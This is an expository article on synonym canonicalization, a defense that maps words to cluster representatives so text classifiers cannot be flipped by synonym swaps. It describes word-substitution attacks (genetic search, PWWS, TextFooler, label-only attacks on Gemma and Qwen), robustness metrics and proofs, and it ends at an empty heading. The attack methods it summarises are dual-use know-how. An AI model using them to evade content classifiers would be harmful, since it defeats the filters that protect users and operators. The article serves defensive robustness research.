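# Synonym canonicalization: making text classifiers invariant to word swaps by construction

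## Synonym attacks on text classifiers and what a guarantee against them means

Synonym canonicalization is a defense for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and legitimate email. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, and a small change of wording can change their output. The designer of the defense divides the vocabulary into clusters of words to be treated as one, such as "film" and "movie", and picks a representative for each cluster. A fixed map, the encoder, replaces every word of an incoming text with its cluster's representative before the text reaches the network. Swapping a word for another in the same cluster therefore leaves the network's input unchanged, so the output cannot change.

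*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents a defense of this kind against synonym swaps. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) develops a more general framework and applies it to typing errors. Both respond to attacks that researchers began to publish in large numbers around 2018.

### How a synonym swap flips a prediction

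*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) tests an attack on a short film review that begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." The classifier, a network that reads a text word by word and gets 90 percent of test reviews right, labeled the review negative with 78.0 percent confidence. The attack program then changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The same network labeled the new version positive with 59.8 percent confidence, although to a human reader it is, if anything, harsher.

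Replacing one word with a synonym is sometimes enough to change a classifier's prediction. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, describe a review whose writer had finally "found" a movie worse than some other. Changing "found" to "discovered" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak generalization, because every text that the network handles well has close variants that were not in the training data, and ordinary training does not force the network to treat those variants the same way as the original.

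The attacker in these experiments usually cannot see inside the model. Alzantot and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the network's design nor its training data, and can only submit texts and see the label and confidence it returns. Some later attacks use only the label.

To say what a defense must withstand, one has to fix which swaps the attacker may make. Write $B(w)$ for the substitution set of a word $w$: all the words that the attacker may put in its place, including $w$ itself. For a text $x$ made of the words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the attacker chooses independently at every position, so the set of all texts within reach is

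$$B(x) = \{(\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i \in B(x_i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The number of variants of a text is the product of the number of options for each word, and it quickly becomes too large to check every variant. A review of 20 words with 5 options each has $5^{20}$ variants, about 95 trillion. A computer that classified a million of them per second would need about three years. Real reviews are longer. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word and counted a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review in a standard collection, with a maximum of $10^{271}$.

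The definition also settles whether a word can be swapped more than once. In the original attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the program looked up substitutes for the already altered text, so a word could change several times and drift away from its first meaning. Jia and colleagues based the allowed swaps on the original text and ruled out repeated ones. Without some such rule, it is hard to define the set of permitted texts, let alone prove anything about it.

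### The attacks, their word lists and the test data

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) splits a word-swap attack into a source of substitutes, which determines $B(w)$, and a method of searching $B(x)$ for a text that the classifier gets wrong.

Attacks commonly take their substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, WordNet or HowNet. Counter-fitted vectors are the most common source. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so ordinary vectors place them close together. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to pull synonyms closer and push antonyms apart, and the attacker then uses a word's nearest neighbors as its substitutes. WordNet, a large lexical database of English, lists synonyms directly, but Zang and colleagues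 point out that it offers few per word and none for many proper nouns. They prefer HowNet, which describes over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words using some 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

The simplest search method is greedy. Wang and colleagues describe a version by Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) that at each step makes the synonym swap that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 altered copies of the text. In each of up to 20 rounds, it combines pairs of the more damaging copies and makes one more swap in each resulting copy. It changed the classifier's label on 97 percent of the correctly classified film reviews it was given, compared with 52 percent for repeated swapping without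 a population.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced the PWWS attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It scores each word by how far its best WordNet synonym lowers the probability of the true label, weighted by how much the prediction depends on that word. It then replaces words in order of score until the predicted label changes. The particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues takes substitutes from HowNet and moves a group of candidate texts toward the best versions found so far. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks words by how much deleting each one affects the prediction. Starting from the top of the ranking, it tries up to 50 counter-fitted neighbors per word, discarding those that have the wrong part of speech or shift the meaning of the sentence too far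 by an automatic score. On film reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, from 90.9 to 13.6 percent while changing 6.1 percent of the words.

These attacks are old, but researchers still use them. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defense against both TextFooler and PWWS.

Most of the results in later sections come from four sources of test data:

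- IMDB is a collection of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, each labeled positive or negative and typically a few hundred words long.
- AG's News contains news articles on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.
- Yahoo! Answers contains questions and answers in ten topic categories, with 1.4 million training texts.
- GLUE is a benchmark that bundles several English language-understanding tasks, of which Jones and colleagues use six.

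Large language models are also vulnerable to synonym attacks. Many people now classify texts by asking such a model for a label, which researchers call zero-shot use, or by fine-tuning the model on labeled examples. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attacked models of both kinds with substitutes from counter-fitted vectors. The attacker saw only the label and could submit at most 100 texts per target. On MR, a set of film reviews about 20 words long, the attack succeeded against zero-shot Gemma 3 in 62.2 percent of cases, changing on average 4.8 percent of the words, or roughly one word per review. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it succeeded in 44.1 percent of cases zero-shot and 32.1 percent after fine-tuning.

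Fine-tuning helped much more on Yelp's longer business reviews, where the attack success rate was 3.9 percent, though 100 attempts can test only a small share of the possible swaps in a long text. Both models are also small, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The evidence for larger models is less direct. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports successful attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but another language model wrote the altered texts, and its changes went beyond synonym swaps.

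### Four ways to count correct answers

Suppose a classifier $f$ faces a test set $D$ of texts $x$ with true labels $y$. Write $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 if not. Clean accuracy is the ordinary measure, the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}.$$

Robust accuracy counts a text only if the classifier is right on every variant within the attacker's reach. The minimum in the formula drops to 0 as soon as one variant fails:

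$$\text{robust} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})=y\}.$$

This is the number a defender wants to know, and in general nobody can compute it, for the reason given above: the minimum runs over trillions of texts or far more. Attack accuracy replaces the minimum by a single text $a(x)$, the one that a particular search came up with:

$$\text{attack} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}, \qquad a(x)\in B(x).$$

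Certified accuracy comes from the other side. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if some procedure has proved that $f$ gives the label $y$ to every member of $B(x)$, and 0 if the procedure has failed to prove it:

$$\text{certified} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} c(x,y).$$

On the same texts and with the same substitution sets, these measures always stand in a fixed order:

$$\text{certified} \le \text{robust} \le \text{attack}.$$

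Certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy, because a text counts toward certified accuracy only if a proof shows that every variant gets the right label, and any such text also counts toward robust accuracy. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, because a classifier that is right on all variants of a text is right on the one that the attack found. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered text is itself a member of $B(x)$.

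A guarantee holds only for the substitutions its proof covers. If the proof covers counter-fitted neighbors but the attacker draws on HowNet, accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy even if the proof is correct.

Ren and colleagues' results show how loose the upper limit can be. They attacked one network, which had 86.55 percent clean accuracy on IMDB, with several methods that all took synonyms from WordNet. Choosing synonyms at random reduced accuracy to 45.36 percent. Going through the text in order and choosing the most damaging synonym for each word reduced it to 10.00 percent, and PWWS reduced it to 5.50 percent. Someone who had tried only the random attack would have thought the network many times more robust than it was.

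Attack search methods have also kept improving. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a new genetic attack to lower a classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 percent, while an older method lowered it only to 27.6 percent. Part of that gain comes from looser rules, since the new attack changes almost twice as many words.

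Many papers instead report a success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips. Attack accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. The network of Alzantot and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 90 percent and the attack had a success rate of 97 percent, so the attack accuracy was about 2.7 percent.

When an upper and a lower limit are both available, they trap the robust accuracy between them. Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB reviews, for the same type of network trained in three ways:

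| Training | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy (genetic attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Ordinary, with randomly swapped copies added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Aimed at provable robustness | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The robust accuracy in the last row is known to within a percentage point, but in the middle row it could be almost anywhere between zero and 35 percent. The two numbers don't show whether the proof procedure was too crude to certify texts that are in fact safe, or whether a better search would have found successful attacks on many of the texts that survived.

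### Why training on attacked texts gives no guarantee

An obvious countermeasure is adversarial training, in which one runs an attack on the training texts, adds the altered copies with their original labels, and trains the classifier again. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) found in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that most published defenses for text are of this kind.

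Training on attacked examples has given mixed results. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews to the training set and retrained the network from scratch. The new network classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no more robust than before on test reviews. Ren and colleagues found that training on the output of PWWS did improve robustness.

Even where adversarial training works, it does not produce a guarantee, because the network learns from only a handful of variants of each text and a guarantee must cover all of them. The middle row of the table above shows a simpler version of the method, which uses four randomly swapped copies of each training review. Jia and colleagues used up to 64 copies and still could not reach high accuracy under attack, which is unsurprising when the typical review has $10^{31}$ variants. Copies chosen by an attack are more useful than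 random ones, but they include only the variants that one particular search finds. Accuracy against that search is therefore an upper limit on accuracy over all variants, and a stronger search can still lower it.

Generating adversarial examples for training is also slow. The genetic attack took Alzantot and colleagues 43.5 seconds per successfully attacked film review on one graphics card. At that rate, a single pass over the 25,000 IMDB training reviews would take more than twelve days, and ideally one would repeat it as the network changes. For their adversarial training baseline, Wang and colleagues used the faster PWWS attack and generated altered examples equal to only a tenth of the training set. Quicker attacks have appeared since, but Bouri and Saoud (2025) note in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that training with them still takes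 much longer than ordinary training.

A guarantee must cover every member of $B(x)$ without checking each one, and there are three main ways to do this. Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes limits on how far the network's output can move when all the words vary over their substitution sets at once. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and uses their vote to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. It needs no access to the network's internals, so *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) could apply it to a commercial language model.

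Canonicalization removes the differences between synonyms before the text reaches the network. If all the substitutes of each word share that word's cluster, the 95 trillion variants of the twenty-word review become the same input, and a single run of the classifier gives the prediction for all of them.

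## Why a shared representative makes the prediction invariant

The two-line proof that canonicalization makes predictions invariant assumes that the attacker can only swap words within the same cluster, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

### The encoder and the proof

Write $\pi$ for the word-level encoder, which sends each word to its cluster's representative, so that $\pi(w) = \pi(w')$ exactly when $w$ and $w'$ share a cluster. The text encoder $\alpha$ applies $\pi$ at every position, and a classifier $g$ labels the result:

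$$\alpha(x) = [\pi(x_1), \dots, \pi(x_L)], \qquad f(x) = g(\alpha(x)).$$

If "film" represents the cluster {film, movie}, then "a dull movie" and "a dull film" both become "a dull film". This notation comes from Jones and colleagues, who train $g$ in the ordinary way on texts that have passed through the same encoder. The representative could in principle be any symbol, since $g$ learns how to interpret it during training. Jones and colleagues use the cluster's most frequent word because they start from BERT, which has already been trained on ordinary English. In the Synonym Encoding Method, Wang and colleagues also put the encoder before the network's input layer and leave the network's design unchanged.

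Now let an attacker turn $x$ into $x'$ by swapping words, and suppose that each new word comes from the same cluster as the word it replaces. Then $\pi(x'_i) = \pi(x_i)$ at every position $i$, and therefore

$$\alpha(x') = \alpha(x),$$
$$f(x') = g(\alpha(x')) = g(\alpha(x)) = f(x).$$

The proof requires only that $g$ be a function, so $g$ can be a large neural network, a decision tree or a list of keywords. It also holds for a text of any length and any number of swaps. Knowing the clusters and every parameter of $g$ does not help an attacker change the prediction through these swaps. The proof does not cover adding or deleting words, because that changes the encoded text.

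The proof guarantees that all variants of a text get the same prediction, but that prediction may be wrong. If $g$ misclassifies a favorable review as unfavorable, it also misclassifies all of the review's variants. An encoder that maps the whole vocabulary to a single symbol satisfies the proof's conditions, but the classifier can then distinguish texts only by their length.

Still, a constant answer makes robustness easy to measure. When the clusters cover every swap in $B(x)$, all members of $B(x)$ get the same label, so

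$$\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})=y\} = \mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\},$$

and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. One can read it off an ordinary test set without running an attack. The clean accuracy in question is that of $f$, encoder included, and it may be lower than the same network would reach on unencoded text.

### What the classifier may see

The second line of the proof fails if $g$ has any access to the original text. "Film" has four letters and "movie" has five, so a classifier that also received the original character count could give different predictions for the two. So could a system that forwards the original text to a second model whenever $g$ has low confidence.

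The line also requires $g$ to be deterministic. A language model that samples its answers can give the same encoded text different labels on different runs. Even then, $x$ and $x'$ have the same probability of getting each label because they have the same encoding. An attacker therefore gains nothing by swapping words, but might get a different label by resubmitting the text.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which classifies a text by a vote over randomly altered copies. It can only estimate the vote shares from a finite sample of those copies, so it certifies a text at a chosen significance level, such as 1 percent. The guarantee from canonicalization has no such error probability.

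Finally, the encoder must give every member of a cluster the same representative. This is easy with a fixed table of words, but it is the hard part in other fields. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, canonicalize images that may have been rotated, scaled or sheared. Formally, they require that all transformed versions of an image map to the same image, and that this image be one of the versions. They cannot list a continuum of rotations in a table, so they search for the version that looks most typical of the classifier's training data. If several versions tie, or the search stops before finding the best one, two copies of the same picture can end up in different poses. They accept this and test experimentally how well the method works.

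Lindner and colleagues also add a gate that leaves an image unchanged if it already looks typical, because needless transformations reduce accuracy. The gate breaks invariance in another way, since two slightly different poses of the same object can both pass through it unchanged. A text encoder that replaces only words that look suspicious would lose the guarantee of invariance for the same reason.

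The converse also holds. *Generalized Reduction to the Isotropy for Flexible Equivariant Neural Fields* (2026) gives the general form, that a function is constant on every class of equivalent items if and only if it can be computed from the class alone. For texts, suppose a classifier $f$, however it was trained, never changes its answer when words are swapped within their clusters. If each representative is a member of its cluster, then $\alpha(x)$ is itself a variant of $x$, so $f(x) = f(\alpha(x))$, and $f$ can serve as its own $g$. Canonicalization can therefore express every fully invariant classifier for a given set of clusters, though some training methods may still find better classifiers than others.

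### When the clusters cover every allowed swap

The allowed swaps form a graph in which each word is a point and an edge joins $w$ and $w'$ whenever the attacker may replace one with the other. If the two words on any edge have different representatives, swapping them changes the encoded text, and some $g$ will label the two encoded texts differently. A guarantee that holds for every $g$ therefore needs $\pi(w) = \pi(w')$ on every edge.

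Equality is transitive. If edges join $w_0$ to $w_1$, $w_1$ to $w_2$ and so on up to $w_k$, then covering them all gives

$$\pi(w_0) = \pi(w_1) = \dots = \pi(w_k).$$

So all the words in a connected component of the graph, meaning words linked by chains of allowed swaps, must go into the same cluster. This condition is also sufficient for invariance, because every allowed swap is between two words in the same component.

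Banning repeated swaps of the same word, as Jia and colleagues did, does not shrink the clusters. Under this rule, an attacker who starts from $w_0$ can reach $w_1$ but not $w_2$. But other texts contain $w_1$ to begin with, and there the attacker can move to $w_2$. The encoder has only one entry for $w_1$, which must match the entries for both $w_0$ and $w_2$. Clusters that cover all single swaps therefore also cover repeated ones.

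The attacker's word lists are often asymmetric. For example, an uncommon word may have "good" among its eight nearest neighbors without being among the eight nearest neighbors of "good". Two words need the same representative even if the attacker can swap them in only one direction, so the graph needs an edge between them if either direction is allowed. Some attacks also allow a swap only where the surrounding sentence stays plausible. Since $\pi$ maps each word without using its context, the graph must contain an edge for every swap that is allowed in at least one sentence.

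In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) prove the corresponding result for any type of input and an attacker who can make any number of changes. A classifier withstands this attacker at every input in a component if and only if it assigns the same label to all of them. They also ignore the direction of changes, and call such a component weakly connected.

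### A chain of five words

Suppose an attacker may swap only adjacent words in the list good, nice, fine, decent, adequate, and may swap each word only once. Each of the four swaps is defensible in a hotel review.

A designer might reasonably split the chain into {good, nice}, represented by "good", and {fine, decent, adequate}, represented by "fine". This covers the swaps good–nice, fine–decent and decent–adequate, but not nice–fine. Encoding changes "The room was nice" to "The room was good" but leaves "The room was fine" unchanged, so $g$ can give the two sentences different predictions.

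| Word in the review | Words the attacker can choose from | Representatives, two clusters | Representatives, one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good, nice | good | good |
| nice | good, nice, fine | good, fine | good |
| fine | nice, fine, decent | good, fine | good |
| decent | fine, decent, adequate | fine | good |
| adequate | decent, adequate | fine | good |

Any boundary within the chain separates two adjacent words, so moving it just leaves a different swap uncovered. Of the 52 ways to divide five words into clusters, only the single cluster of five covers all four swaps. That cluster makes the guarantee complete, but the classifier now treats "good" and "adequate" as the same word, even though the attacker could never have exchanged them and they mean different things in a hotel review.

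### Why synonym chains grow long

The example works because similarity, unlike equality, is not transitive. Attackers who use word vectors typically allow a swap when two words are closer than some distance $\delta$. If "good" is within $\delta$ of "nice" and "nice" is within $\delta$ of "fine", then "good" is only guaranteed to be within $2\delta$ of "fine". After $k$ steps the bound is $k\delta$, which soon becomes too large to exclude any word.

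Words with several senses make the problem worse, because a chain of synonyms can enter a word through one sense and leave through another. *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives*, by Kamps, Marx and colleagues, linked every pair of words that WordNet lists as synonyms and found that four steps lead from "good" to "bad": good, sound, heavy, big, bad. Each step is correct for some sense of the words. For example, a sound sleeper is a heavy sleeper, and a bad storm is a big one. WordNet gives "good" 25 senses and "bad" 14, so chains can enter and leave these words in many ways.

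The same graph has one connected component of 5,427 adjectives, a quarter of all the adjectives in WordNet. The next largest has 30. For verbs, the largest component contains 57 percent of the total. Kamps and colleagues point out that random graphs behave similarly. As one adds edges, the small groups grow at different rates, and at a certain density many of them join into a giant component. In the simplest random graphs, this happens at about one edge per point on average.

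Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighboring words as one. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single component that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 had no neighbors, leaving only about 6,500 in groups of moderate size. "Good" and "bad" are too far apart in the counter-fitted vectors behind the word lists to be swapped directly, but chains of other words connect them. A film review classifier that used this encoding would be perfectly invariant but nearly useless, because it couldn't tell "good" from "bad". Jia and colleagues concluded that merging would lose too much information and used interval bound propagation instead.

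*SAFER* offers indirect evidence that these components mix meanings. Ye and colleagues call two words "connected synonymously" if a path of synonyms joins them. They draw a word's random substitutes from the words connected to it, normally only the 100 closest. When they raised the limit to 1,000, clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 88.1 to 67.5 percent.

### Texts with a few reachable encodings

If the full components are too large, a designer can leave some edges uncovered. The attacker can then make some texts encode in several ways, called their reachable encodings. With the two clusters above, "good food, decent staff" has one reachable encoding, so the two-line proof still applies. "Nice room, fine view" has four, because the attacker can make each adjective encode to either representative.

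We can run $g$ on all four encodings. If every answer is right, the classifier is right on all nine variants of the phrase. A wrong answer means a real attack exists, because some permitted sequence of swaps produces that encoding. This makes the check exact, unlike one based on interval bounds. Jones and colleagues build their clusters so that most texts have few reachable encodings, and compute robust accuracy by checking them.

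However, the check proves something weaker than invariance. It holds for only one text and one $g$, and it must be repeated after the classifier is retrained. The number of reachable encodings also doubles with each word like "nice", so a text with 20 such words has $2^{20}$, or about a million. That is far fewer than its 3.5 billion variants, but still a lot to check for one review.

In return, the classifier may change its answer somewhere along a chain. Suppose it labels one-word reviews, treating "good" and "nice" as positive and the other three words as negative. An attacker who may swap each word once can flip only "nice" and "fine". If satisfied guests mostly write "good" and dissatisfied ones mostly write "adequate", the classifier is right on most reviews, and the attacker cannot change its answer on them. If all five words shared a single cluster, the classifier would have to give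 both groups of guests the same label.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes the same trade-off for inputs such as images, which the attacker may move by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. Small steps connect any image to any other, so all images form one component, and a classifier that was robust at every point would have to give them all the same label. The paper instead lets the classifier abstain near the boundary between two labels. It also proves that if a classifier is robust at two inputs and labels them differently, they must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. For one-word reviews, the two words must be at least three swaps apart, as "good" and "decent" are, because they cannot be neighbors or share a neighbor.

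How much accuracy full invariance gives up therefore depends on the attacker. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues prove that if the attacker can undo every change and apply as many as desired, merging whole components does not lower the best achievable robust accuracy. Such an attacker can move an input anywhere in its component, so a classifier that uses two labels within a component cannot be robust there. The theorem does not extend to an attacker who can swap each word only once, as the hotel reviews show, or to one whose changes work in only one direction. In their example of a one-way attack, the attacker can turn a rare input, 2 percent of the total, into either of two common inputs with different labels, but cannot reverse the change. Giving all three inputs the same label yields at most 49 percent accuracy, while a classifier that gives up on the rare input can reach 98 percent.

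### Network traffic and program code

Computer security researchers used the same idea long before it was applied to synonyms. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of an attack, but different computers can interpret the same packets differently, and an attacker can exploit this. In an example from *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001), the attacker sends two conflicting packets for each of four letters, so that one version spells "nice" and the other spells "root", the name of the administrator's account. Some computers keep the first version of a repeated packet and others keep the second, so the detection system cannot tell which word the recipient has read.

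Their solution is a traffic normalizer, a device on the line into the site that resolves such ambiguities before the packets reach the monitor. For instance, it can overwrite the data in a repeated packet with the data from the first version. Unlike a text encoder, the normalizer also changes what the recipient gets, which can break things. An attacker can send packets that expire after they pass the monitor but before they reach their target. Extending the lifetime of every packet prevents this but also disables traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring. Handley and colleagues list more than 70 possible normalizations and let each site decide which are worth the disruption.

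They also discuss having the monitor follow every possible interpretation separately, which is the counterpart of checking each reachable encoding. This works when there are only two interpretations, as when the monitor does not know whether a computer uses Backspace or Delete to erase a character. The eight conflicting packets already allow 16 interpretations, and each further pair doubles the number.

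Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues studied classifiers that identify a program's author from its coding style. An attacker can disguise the style without changing what the program does, for example by rewriting one kind of loop as another. The defense rewrites every program into a standard form before classification, turning all "for" loops into "while" loops and all single-precision numbers into double-precision ones. Against a published attack, classifiers with this defense were more than 45 percentage points more accurate than adversarially trained ones, and they took less than 12 hours to prepare instead of more than 20 days.

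In practice, finding a program's exact standard form is too slow, because the number of equivalent programs can grow exponentially with the number of rewriting rules. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues instead apply simplifying rules one after another until none fits. This usually comes close to the standard form but may leave two equivalent programs in different forms. They also handle only 35 of the attack's 42 rewriting options, excluding, among others, the renaming of variables and functions. A word encoder avoids the search problem because a vocabulary is small enough to find all its connected components once and store them in a table.

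## The Synonym Encoding Method: clustering words by frequency and distance

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) also stores its encoder in a table, but it builds its clusters in one pass through the dictionary instead of computing connected components. Once a word gets a representative, that representative never changes. The resulting clusters can be smaller than the connected components, which preserves more meaning, but some swaps can still change the encoding.

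*Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, September 2019) was the first published version of the method. The 2021 conference version has a new title, a fourth author and a slightly different algorithm. The steps below follow the 2021 version.

### How the algorithm fills the table

The algorithm needs a list of synonyms for every word. It measures the straight-line distance between words in a counter-fitted version of GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The synonyms of $w$ are its $k$ nearest words, provided they lie within a distance $\delta$:

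$$\mathrm{Syn}(w, \delta, k) = \{\hat{w}_1, \dots, \hat{w}_k : \|w - \hat{w}_1\| \le \dots \le \|w - \hat{w}_k\| < \delta\}.$$

If only three words lie within $\delta$, the list has three entries, and if none do, it is empty. Wang and colleagues set $\delta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$.

They call a word's representative its code. At the start no word has one, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word.
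2. Go to the next word $w$. If it already has a code, skip it.
3. If any word in $\mathrm{Syn}(w, \delta, k)$ has a code, give $w$ the code of the closest such word. Otherwise, $w$ becomes its own code.
4. Give the code of $w$ to every word in its list that has none yet.
5. Return to step 2 until the dictionary runs out.

The representative is always the most frequent word in its cluster. The method processes words from most to least frequent, so any more frequent word would already have a code.

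We can apply the method to the hotel-review words from the previous section, where only adjacent words in the list "good", "nice", "fine", "decent", "adequate" are synonyms. Suppose "good" occurs 1,000 times in the training texts, "nice" 400, "decent" 200, "fine" 150 and "adequate" 50.

| Turn | Word | Synonyms | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | nice | No synonym has a code, so "good" keeps itself and passes its code to "nice" |
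| 2 | nice | good, fine | Already has a code; skipped |
| 3 | decent | fine, adequate | No synonym has a code, so "decent" keeps itself and passes its code to "fine" and "adequate" |
| 4 | fine | nice, decent | Already has a code; skipped |
| 5 | adequate | decent | Already has a code; skipped |

The algorithm again produces the clusters {good, nice} and {decent, fine, adequate}, which don't cover the swap between "nice" and "fine". On the second turn, "nice" already has a code, so the algorithm skips it without giving that code to "fine". "Fine" therefore still has no code when the algorithm reaches "decent".

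### The stated aim and what the algorithm delivers

Wang and colleagues describe their goal as an encoder $E$ such that $E(x') = x$ for every text $x'$ within some small distance of a text $x$. No encoder can literally do this for all texts. Every text is at distance zero from itself, so $E$ would have to leave every text unchanged, and it could not then map a different text $x'$ to $x$.

Invariance only needs a text and its neighbors to share some encoding, but even this requires merging each connected component of the synonym graph into a single cluster. SEM does not always do this, so it guarantees exact invariance to swaps within a cluster but not to swaps between clusters.

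A word becomes a representative only if none of its synonyms has a code yet, and all of them then receive its code. No swap can therefore change the encoding of a representative if the attacker uses the same synonym lists as the encoder. SEM meets the stated goal for a text made up entirely of representatives, because the text is its own encoding and all its variants map to it. In the example, the representatives "good" and "decent" make up 1,200 of the 1,800 occurrences. "Adequate" is also safe, because its only synonym is in the same cluster. Swaps can change the encoding of "nice" and "fine", which account for 550 occurrences, or about 31 percent.

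Sorting by frequency helps because the fully protected words then tend to be the most common ones. Words visited early are less likely to have a synonym that already has a code, so they are more likely to become representatives.

### Accuracy under attack

Wang and colleagues tested SEM against three attacks: the greedy search of Kuleshov and colleagues, PWWS, and the genetic attack. The classifiers were a convolutional network (word-CNN), which detects informative phrases of three to five words, two recurrent networks (LSTM and Bi-LSTM), which process a text word by word, and BERT. The table gives accuracy on IMDB in percent. The second column shows the undefended network's accuracy under whichever of the three attacks lowered it most.

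| Network | Undefended, worst attack | SEM, no attack | SEM, greedy | SEM, PWWS | SEM, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-CNN | 4.4 | 86.8 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| LSTM | 2.2 | 86.8 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 1.8 | 87.6 | 73.1 | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| BERT | 24.5 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

This is a large improvement. Adversarial training on PWWS examples, by comparison, left the three smaller networks with between 3 and 21 percent accuracy. SEM also helped on the other two datasets. On Yahoo! Answers, the worst attack reduced the undefended word-CNN's accuracy from 68.4 to 10.3 percent, but with SEM accuracy fell only from 65.8 to 49.4 percent. On AG's News, the worst attack reduced the accuracy of the networks with SEM by between 4 and 10 points.

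Wang and colleagues attacked only 200 texts per dataset because the attacks are slow. In their 2019 experiments, the genetic attack took 35 to 45 minutes per text, or more than five days for 200 texts on one network. With samples this small, differences of two or three points in the table mean little.

The word-CNN's drop in accuracy from 86.8 to 66.4 percent is far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error for 200 texts is about 2.4 points. If the clusters covered every swap the attacker made, accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy on the same texts. Each review whose classification the attack flipped must therefore contain at least one swap between words with different codes.

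We can only infer which swaps these were. Most likely, many of them crossed a border between clusters, as nice–fine does. The 2019 version defines the attackers' synonyms with the same function $\mathrm{Syn}$ that the encoder uses, and if $\delta$ and $k$ were the same too, only swaps across borders could have changed the encoder's output. If the attackers had longer synonym lists than the encoder, some of the damage came from words that SEM never treated as synonyms.

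On IMDB, the genetic attack changed 9.3 percent of words against an undefended word-CNN and 4.3 percent against SEM. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to most words offering the attack no benefit at the first replacement. This would be expected if most synonyms share a code and some do not.

Wang and colleagues also tested networks with SEM on texts that an attack had altered to fool an undefended network. These attacks chose their swaps without feedback from the encoded classifier, so a swap would cross a cluster border only by accident. On AG's News, the word-CNN with SEM classified 87.0 percent of the greedy attack's transferred texts correctly, compared with 80.0 percent when the same attack targeted it directly. The figures were 90.5 and 85.5 percent for the LSTM, and 91.0 and 87.5 percent for the Bi-LSTM. An attacker who can query the encoded classifier does more damage, presumably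 because the search can then find swaps that cross a border.

BERT's result is harder to explain. With SEM, its accuracy on IMDB fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 percent under each of the three attacks, a difference smaller than one text in 200. The attacks may have changed almost none of BERT's predictions, with the 0.2-point drop reflecting which texts were in the sample. But BERT's own robustness cannot be the whole reason, since the greedy attack reduced its accuracy from 92.3 to 24.5 percent without SEM. Perhaps the encoder removed most of the attacker's options and BERT coped with the few that remained. If so, this robustness was observed for one network on one dataset and has not been proven. With SEM, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 88.5 percent on AG's News and from 76.2 to 66.4 percent on Yahoo! Answers.

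Later tests also show that the word-CNN remains vulnerable. Bouri and Saoud measured 61.5 to 63.5 percent for a CNN with SEM on IMDB under three attacks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) repeat these figures in *S-GBT*.

### Why the visiting order matters

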